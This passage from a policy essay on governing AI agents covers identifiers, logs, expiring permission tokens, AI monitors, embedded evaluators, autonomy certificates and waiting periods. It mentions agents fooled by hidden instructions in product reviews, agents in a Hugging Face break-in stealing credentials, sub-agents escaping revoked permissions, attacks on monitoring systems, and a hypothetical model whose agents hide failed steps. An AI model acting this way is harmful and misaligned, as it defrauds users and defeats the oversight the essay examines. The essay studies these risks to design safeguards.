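| The agent company looks for the operator | It searches thousands of sessions that used the same address that day | It looks up one agent card and finds the account |
| The agent company responds | It may never find the right account | It stops the agent and checks what else the account bought |

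The identifier replaces weeks of requests with a quick search, but the search leads to an account, not necessarily to a person. If the thief opened the account under a stolen name, the search could identify them only if the agent company had checked its customers' identities, as banks do. The company also has to sign each identifier cryptographically, or the thief could copy somebody else's.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace agents that do not identify themselves. An investigator puts a distinctive phrase, called a canary, where a suspicious agent will read it, and the company that provides the agent then searches its records for the phrase. In tests on real agents, simple phrases worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. To counter evasion, the paper proposes canaries that survive paraphrasing and that an agent cannot filter out without doing its own task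 worse.

This method needs no universal register, but the agent company must have records and be willing to search them. The shop also has to plant the canary phrase while the agent is on its site. The phrase would help three weeks later only if the shop had shown a different one to every visitor.

### Who would use identifiers

Some companies have begun identifying agents without waiting for a law. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests, and in October 2025 the card network Visa announced a protocol that lets shops recognise approved agents. A signature like OpenAI's shows which company's product sent a request but not which customer was using the product, so a shop would still have to ask OpenAI.

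In January 2026 the AI centre at NIST, the American standards agency, asked companies and researchers how to secure agents against attacks such as hidden instructions on web pages. In February NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, control what each may do and record its actions, largely with standards they already use for staff and software. The AI centre also launched an initiative to develop common standards for agents. None of this work is binding. The concept paper concentrates on agents that an organisation runs itself, which it can register much as it registers employees. The camera shop has a harder problem because the agent it deals with belongs to a stranger.

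An agent can also lose access by identifying itself honestly. An identifier would have made it even easier for Amazon to block Meta's Muse. If a few large shops and card networks decide whose identifiers to accept, a start-up's agent might be unable to buy anything, even if it is safe. Legislators could require platforms to accept any identifier that meets a public standard and to give reasons for rejecting an agent. The platforms would object, with some justification, that they pay for much of the fraud.

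A thief can avoid identifiers by downloading an open-weight model, which its developer has published for anyone to run, and running the agent at home. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could watch for large deployments, since these use a lot of rented computing power. That might catch somebody running 10,000 agents, but not a thief using one agent to buy a camera. The shop could refuse orders from agents without identifiers, but to enforce the rule it would have to make its human customers prove that they are human.

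Identifiers would therefore work best when honest users' agents make mistakes, and when criminals use a commercial service because it is easier. These could still be a large share of cases, but the share will shrink if open-weight agents become as capable and convenient as commercial ones.

### Logs from more than one company

Now suppose the account belongs to an honest customer who asked for a $40 camera bag. The identifier leads to the right account, but the customer doesn't know why the agent bought a camera instead.

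The agent company's log could show that the agent read a product review containing a hidden instruction to buy the camera and send it to the locker. The shop's log could show that six other agents sent cameras to the same locker that week. If both logs use the same identifiers, an investigator can match them and find the fraud. Kolt notes that such records make AI agents in some ways easier to track than human agents.

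The main obstacles to logging are privacy and the length of time logs must be kept. Chan and colleagues argue that logs may need to be kept after an agent stops running, because its effects can appear late and a user can start another agent with the same memory. But they found that language model companies increasingly offered business customers little or no logging. Under one such arrangement, Google kept logs for only 72 hours. With that limit, the agent company's log would have been deleted more than two weeks before the cardholder complained about the camera.

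Keeping logs for longer creates a surveillance problem. If agents handle a person's shopping, correspondence and tax returns, their logs record much of that person's life, and the company that holds the logs can see all of it. Chan and colleagues warn that companies or governments could abuse this access. They propose giving each party only the records and detail it needs. A regulator might receive monthly totals by default, and identifiable records only if it showed a compelling need and an independent adjudicator approved. They cite the American derivatives regulator, the CFTC, which collects identifiable information only on traders above a certain size.

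An agent company could also give each shop a different number for the same agent, so that two shops could not combine their records into a profile of the customer. The company could still link the purchases in an investigation, but it could also use them to profile the customer itself.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support standards for identifiers and work with developers to understand how agents behave. It notes that researchers have protected privacy by studying logs of agents doing test tasks instead of customers' logs. Test logs can reveal common weaknesses, such as obeying hidden instructions in reviews, but they can't explain what happened to the camera.

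The logging laws described earlier do not require an agent company and a shop to compare their records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says infrastructure for identifying agents and shaping their behaviour is becoming more important, but is less developed for detecting and remedying harm.

### Permissions that expire

An agent that has its user's password can do almost anything the user can until somebody changes the password. The user could instead give it a token, a limited digital permission that might, for example, let it spend up to $100 at one shop before midnight. The shop or bank checks the token before accepting an order. A $100 limit would have blocked the purchase of the $900 camera even though the hidden instruction had fooled the agent.

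Software companies have used tokens for years to give one application access to another, and the Model Context Protocol uses the same method to connect agents to online tools. So the technology is cheap and familiar. Users are the weaker point, because someone who has to set a limit for every task may soon choose the highest one. Tokens also do little against a thief who uses their own agent, because the thief sets its limits. In that case, the company that provides the agent or the bank has to withdraw the agent's permissions.

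How quickly withdrawing permission stops an agent depends on what the shops check. Suppose an agent takes 120 actions an hour and its tokens last an hour. If shops accept any unexpired token, the agent can continue for another 30 minutes on average, or 60 actions, after somebody withdraws its permission at a random moment. Five-minute tokens would reduce that to about five actions, but the issuer would have to issue 12 times as many tokens. If shops instead checked every order with the issuer, withdrawal would take effect almost immediately, but no agent could buy anything while the issuer's servers were down.

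Agents can also start other agents to do parts of a task, and Chan and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had a method for determining when an agent had done so. If each of these sub-agents has its own token, withdrawing the first agent's token does not stop them. An issuer can solve this by making every sub-agent's token depend on the original, so that withdrawing the original disables them all. This does not stop agents that find or steal other credentials, as some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

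### Using AI to monitor agents

A company can also inspect an agent's actions as they happen and pause a suspicious one, much as a bank holds an unusual card payment until the customer confirms it. This doesn't require the company to keep a log, so monitoring is easier to reconcile with privacy. But agents act faster than people can review, so another AI system usually has to do most of the monitoring. Some large laboratories already use such monitors on their own agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers how the company monitors internal use, how it evaluates its monitors, and what their limitations are.

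Legislators could require the same of every company that runs agents, but they would have to decide how accurate a monitor must be. The automated check in Claude Code blocked 89% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. Suppose an equally sensitive monitor watches a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would catch 89 harmful actions, miss 11 and raise about 5,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in 57 would be real. At three minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 32 people working eight hours a day. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more harmful actions.

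A monitor's misses may also follow a pattern, since agents built on the same model can share weaknesses and a monitor built on that model may have them too. Attackers will also look for whatever the monitor overlooks. A METR staff member who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for agents discovered several new vulnerabilities. A law that only required companies to have a monitor would treat good and useless monitors alike. A better law would require outside tests of how many harmful actions the monitor misses and how many false alarms it raises.

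Even a good monitor suits only certain problems. Chan and colleagues recommend real-time monitoring mainly for breaches of clear rules, such as spending caps and limits on tools, because the monitor has to decide immediately. It would catch an agent that exceeds its budget more easily than a housing agent whose rankings become unfair over several months. Other problems, such as the collusion between petrol stations' pricing algorithms, appear only when somebody combines data from several companies.

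### Evaluators who work inside AI companies

Identifiers and tokens help little with models that a laboratory has not released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problems behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught them. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants outside evaluators to work inside the laboratories with the same access as employees.

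Anthropic committed to this in September 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The team has six members, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them company equipment and workspace. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) writes in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that their access is nearly the same as that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

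The new arrangement differs considerably from METR's previous terms and gives Anthropic no veto. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact anything, but did neither.

The ability to redact still matters a lot. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff held about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence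 METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, and METR could disclose that there were redactions, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust.

OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-like access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, whose assignments are narrower:

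- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
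- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The two roles are more alike in access than in authority.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | American bank examiners |
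|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk team | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | A legal right to examine the bank's affairs |
| Publication | METR publishes, without a company veto | Two public reports | A public report, but no results on internal-only models | Examination reports are confidential |
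| Redaction | The company can remove non-public information | The company can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | The company can request removal of non-public information | Does not arise |
| Power to order changes | None | None | None | Yes, and regulators can impose penalties |

The evaluators can therefore tell the public more than bank examiners can, but they can't make a company do anything. The restriction on Transluce is particularly important because it would prevent Transluce from publishing results about a model like the internal one involved in the Hugging Face break-in. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which may be able to act on them.

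Apollo's terms also limit what it can learn from staff and what it can publish. If an employee tells Apollo that a team ignored an alert, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, as NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. This requirement would discourage many employees from reporting problems.

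Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The evaluators can still report much of what they were refused. Transluce, for example, will publish which requests for further access OpenAI approved and declined. OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security hole but less so for a finding that the company has broken a promise.

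In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison with banks altogether. Gyges argues that METR is too small, that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will, and that METR's staff are too close to people at AI companies to meet the standards that apply to accountants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It takes donations rather than fees, but says that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

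The point about revocable authority is the most serious, because an evaluator that expects to need access next year has a reason to be careful about what it writes this year. Gyges published this in September, before METR showed that it would publicly disclose how much Anthropic had redacted. METR's willingness to do so is some evidence of independence, but the company still controls access. A law that gave evaluators a right of entry and let a public body choose them would remove most of their dependence on the company's consent.

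Evaluators with legal authority could still miss important problems. The OCC, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan when the bank lost money on derivatives in 2012. They had the authority to ask about the trades but did not examine them closely until newspapers had reported on them.

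## Proposals for laws that can be revised quickly

An examiner who finds a new danger can act on it only if the rules cover it, and legislators often write the rules before anyone knows what the dangers will be. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change how it develops, but they know too little about its effects to choose well. By the time the harm is obvious, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

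The EU AI Act shows both halves of the dilemma. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, long before companies sold today's agents, and its first high-risk rules will apply six years and eight months after that proposal. By then, a city may have dismissed the caseworkers whose work its AI housing agent took over. AI has advanced much faster than the legislation. Amodei points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, while four years earlier they could barely write a coherent line.

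Collingridge's advice was to prefer decisions that are cheap to correct. Adaptive governance applies this to law, as a cycle of four steps:

1. Trigger. An incident, a test result or a date in the calendar starts a review.
2. Evidence. Somebody collects data on what the technology does.
3. Decision. A person or body with authority decides whether the rule still works.
4. Revision. The new rule takes effect, and the cycle starts again.

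After the Hugging Face break-in, California completed only the first two steps. The state had a trigger and, within weeks, considerable evidence, but only the legislature could change the definition of a reportable incident. A regulator with that power could have acted sooner, though someone would have to oversee how it used the power.

### Powers that are already in law

| Power | Who can change the rule | How fast | Who checks the change |
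|---|---|---|---|
| Add high-risk uses to the EU list, or change the EU's compute threshold | The Commission | Three to six months after the Commission adopts the change | Parliament or the Council can block it |
| Scheduled reviews of the EU Act | Parliament and the Council, after a Commission report | Usually years | The full legislative process |
| EU regulatory sandboxes | Nobody, since they only supply evidence | Months for each test | The supervising authority |
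| California's review of definitions | The legislature, after a report from the Department of Technology | Yearly reports, then a new law | The legislature and the governor |

The Commission's power to amend the high-risk list suits agents better than the list itself does, because Article 7 requires the Commission to consider how autonomously a system acts and whether a person can override it. But the Commission can add a use only if it falls within the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It could probably add agents that change a power station's software, since critical infrastructure is one of the eight areas, but not coding agents in general, since software development isn't covered.

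For models, the Commission can adjust the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient. It can also designate models below the threshold, using criteria that include their level of autonomy and the tools they can access. The Commission does not appear to have used any of these powers for agents.

They may also be slower than they look, because the Commission has to consult experts and draft the change before the three to six months begin. The July 2026 amendment to the Act went through the full legislative process, from proposal to entry into force, in about eight months. That was unusually fast, because many companies wanted the postponement and the old deadline was weeks away. The original Act took more than three years.

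The Act also requires the Commission to review the high-risk list and the banned practices every year, to report by August 2028 on whether the high-risk list needs new areas, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029. If a report recommended a new area for general-purpose agents, adding it would still require another round of legislation.

California's first review is due by 1 January 2027, so it has not yet changed anything for agents. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department could therefore tell the legislature that efficient training has let capable models fall below the threshold. The list does not include "critical safety incident", the definition that left out the break-in.

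A regulatory sandbox helps with the evidence step. Suppose a city tries its housing agent on real applications for six months under a regulator's supervision. If the company follows the agreed plan in good faith, the regulator cannot fine it for breaching the AI Act, but it must still pay for any damage to others. The regulator could see how the agent's notes change its rankings and learn what a rule on memory should require. But one agent in one city is a small sample, and a company under observation will probably be unusually careful.

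EU countries were supposed to set up regulatory sandboxes by August 2026, but the July amendment extended the deadline. No sandbox seems to have led to a change in the rules for agents. Singapore's government is testing AI agents, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

### Singapore's framework for agents

Singapore published guidance written specifically for agents on 22 January 2026. The Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the ministry's announcement, lists four things that an organisation should do:

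- assess the risks first, choose suitable tasks and limit the agent's autonomy, tools and data
- make people accountable, with checkpoints where the agent needs human approval
- apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, such as testing it and letting it reach only approved services
- inform and train the people who use it

A retailer that followed this framework would check what its hiring agent can access before determining the agent's legal category. The framework also covers general office agents and coding agents, which the EU's high-risk list mostly leaves out.

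Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Nobody can fine a retailer merely for ignoring the checkpoints. If its agent then causes harm, a court might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

IMDA can revise the framework without asking parliament because the framework is not a statute. IMDA calls it a living document and invites feedback and case studies, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore launches governance framework for agentic AI*. IMDA seems to have reworded the text since January, and in one version it accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow "becomes impractical at scale".

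*Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards* (Tan, 2026) reported that on 7 October Singapore's government said its existing guidelines apply to agents and that it was reviewing its safeguards. A week later, reports of agents acting in unintended ways prompted IMDA to launch a starter kit for testing agents. The kit checks which tools an agent used, what data it accessed and what decisions it made, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026). IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for private testing firms on the same day, according to *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (AsiaOne, 2026).

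Singapore therefore added practical guidance about three months after the summer's incidents, while Europe's standards bodies were still drafting theirs. It could act quickly partly because guidance takes away no one's rights, so a mistake in it does little harm. But the companies most likely to follow it were already careful.

### Permissions graded by autonomy

A regulator could also leave the law unchanged and change what a particular agent may do. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), Kevin Feng and co-authors sort agents by the role left to the user. The examples in the table apply their levels to an agent that pays invoices.

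| Level | User's role | What the invoice agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Carries out single steps when told to |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the user |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone but asks before risky steps, such as large payments |
| 5 | Observer | Works alone while the user can only watch or stop it |

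Interface's five levels, by comparison, help decide who pays after an accident. Feng and co-authors want an independent body to issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given setting. They suggest setting that level by testing how little human involvement the agent needs to reach a required accuracy. If the invoice agent needs somebody to approve large payments in order to pay the right supplier 99.9% of the time, it gets level 4.

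The certifier could lower one agent's level in a day without changing any other agent's. A certificate could also set different levels for different tasks, which would help with general agents that are reliable at sorting email but not at handling money. But certificates are only a proposal, and a law would have to specify who appoints the certifiers and who hears a company's appeal.

A lower level may protect people less than it seems. Moving an agent from level 5 to level 4 adds human approval, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. A certificate that also removed the agent's access to the bank account would be safer.

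Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act of 2026, a bill in the US Congress, has a simpler version of the same idea. It would require consumer agents to keep records of their actions and to work under permissions that are limited in scope and can be withdrawn by the user. The Regulatory Review reports that the bill would leave NIST to identify technical standards for how agents identify themselves to online platforms. The statute could then stay the same while the technology changed.

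### Private regulators with public targets

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, would hand much of the detailed rule-writing to private companies. Their paper *Regulatory Markets* (2023) argues that governments lack the expertise and speed to write technical rules for AI, but can still decide what results they want. For agents that make payments, it could work like this:

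1. The government sets a target, such as no more than one unauthorised payment in 100,000.
2. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods are likely to achieve this.
3. Every company that runs such agents must choose a licensed regulator and pay for its services.
4. Each regulator writes its own rules. One might require spending caps, and another might monitor every payment.
5. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator whose clients miss the target.

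If agents learned to get around spending caps, a private regulator could change its rules within days. Competition would also reward regulators that meet the target cheaply.

It might equally reward lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by supervising the regulators, so the government still needs its own expertise. To be 95% confident that a regulator's clients meet the target in this example, officials would need to examine about 300,000 payments and find none unauthorised, which would take 15,000 hours at three minutes per payment.

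Customers' complaints would cut that cost for payments, since people notice missing money. They would help much less with a hiring agent, because a rejected applicant rarely knows whether the ranking was fair. Governments also have to be able to state the target, which is hard when two different lists are both defensible, as with the housing agent.

No country appears to regulate agents this way yet. A 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have created private bodies to certify AI systems, but it did not become law. Singapore's accredited testing firms resemble the second step, but without the compulsory target.

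### Amodei's plan

The most detailed recent proposal for the largest developers comes from one of them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation on 30 November. Besides evaluators based inside the laboratories, he wants:

- a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents
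- compulsory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks
- government power to block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model may help to improve later ones
- a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry

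The waiting period is the most adaptive part. It would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially without a new law. It is meant to prevent a chain in which each model builds its successor without people understanding the result. For the last principle, Amodei prefers to block models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, calls the combination close to a licence to train, since an agency could stop a model even without imminent danger.

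Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he would also let states go further than the federal law in most areas and would not let companies escape liability by complying with it.

According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period for its own models, and the period could grow over time. The company has also delayed training its next model from November to January.

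In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used his group's model to estimate that a 60-to-90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians from very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer period generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks it should be longer, and would rather pause AI research while governments negotiate.

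Congress has passed none of these proposals. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, says in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation the new Democratic Congress enacts. Pacing AI raises Collingridge's dilemma again, with less time to resolve it. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody yet agrees on what pacing would involve, and that if experts don't work out a mechanism now, policymakers will adopt a flawed one later.

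### A capability jump between two annual reviews

Large jumps in AI capability within a year are a realistic possibility. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer. Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a laboratory finishes training a model whose agents can work alone for two weeks, up from two days for the previous model. Training the new model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so it falls below California's threshold.

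| Date | California's annual review alone | With a 90-day waiting period and power to block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | The laboratory starts using the model to build its successor | The laboratory must not do so yet, and licensed testers start work |
| April 2027 | Nothing is due | Testers find that the agents sometimes hide failed steps, and the agency extends the wait |
| 30 May 2027 | The successor has had three months of the model's help | The wait would have ended today without the extension |
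| 1 January 2028 | The state's report recommends a new definition of a frontier model | The agency has had ten months of evidence |
| 1 January 2029 | A new definition takes effect, if the legislature passed it in 2028 | |

The annual review takes 22 months to cover a new model, unless two thirds of the legislature vote to treat the change as urgent. A new model triggers the waiting period, rather than a calendar date, so the period starts on the day training ends.

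However, somebody has to decide what counts as "significantly greater capabilities". If the law set the threshold at a 10% gain on some index, a laboratory could release five models in a row that each scored 8% higher than the one before. The fifth would score 47% higher than the model the laboratory started with (1.08⁵ ≈ 1.47), and none would have had to wait. The agency could prevent this by measuring each model against the last one that went through a waiting period.

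The waiting period also restricts only using the model for AI research. Unless the agency blocked the release, a bookkeeping firm could run its agent on the new model from the first day. Customers would therefore still need permission limits or certificates that lapse when the model changes.

### Legal certainty and democratic control

A company that spends 18 months building a hiring agent may have to redo its tests if a regulator changes the rules in month 12, and that risk may stop it from starting the project. Regulators can reduce this problem by keeping the basic duty fixed, changing only the technical details and giving notice of changes. They can reserve faster powers for serious dangers.

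Laws that are hard to revise do not guarantee certainty either. The EU postponed its rules for listed high-risk uses by 16 months, about a month before they were due to apply. Companies that had prepared on time had spent money that slower competitors had not.

Flexible rules also move decisions from elected legislators to officials. In the EU, Parliament and the Council can block the Commission's changes to the high-risk list or revoke its power to make them, but they can't amend the changes. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to state plainly that an agency may lengthen a waiting period, or a laboratory could challenge each extension in court.

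An order to stop a training run could cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but would rather have officials make those calls than let companies judge their own risks. As a safeguard, each order could lapse after 90 days unless a court confirmed it. The agency could then act at once but would have to show its evidence soon afterwards.

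### Regulatory capture and small firms

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that leading companies shape an industry's rules to suit themselves. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially with a single family of models. He thinks the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

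His point about fixed costs is arithmetically sound. If outside testing cost $5 million per model, a laboratory with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it to test one model, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half.

But Amodei's plan applies only to companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh notes, so most of the businesses Sacks describes would be exempt. Sacks's criticism would apply to a new laboratory catching up with the leaders, which would face the full cost before it had much revenue. It would also apply if legislators later lowered the threshold, which a flexible law makes easier. Exempting small models leaves a different gap. Safety advocates have long warned that people can download such models and remove most of their safeguards.

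Capture can occur even when a law's costs are low. Anthropic already hosts outside evaluators and observes a waiting period, so a law based on its practices would require fewer changes from Anthropic than from its rivals. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, shares this concern despite supporting regulation. He thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The plan would still be stricter than Anthropic's own policy, since even a 60-day wait is more than four times as long as its current one.

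The risk of capture is probably greater after a law passes. Each revision gives companies another chance to lobby and usually attracts less public attention than the original vote. A laboratory can send ten specialists to every consultation, while a tenants' group worried about housing agents may not hear about any of them. Publishing the evidence for each change and paying for independent experts would help. Cohen similarly told Stanton that society needs AI expertise that AI companies do not own.

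*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval regime. That would spare small firms the cost of testing in advance, and courts adapt as they decide new cases. But a court can act only after someone has been harmed and sued, so liability is the slowest of these ways to respond to a capability jump. A small firm could also face a claim far larger than the cost of the tests it avoided.
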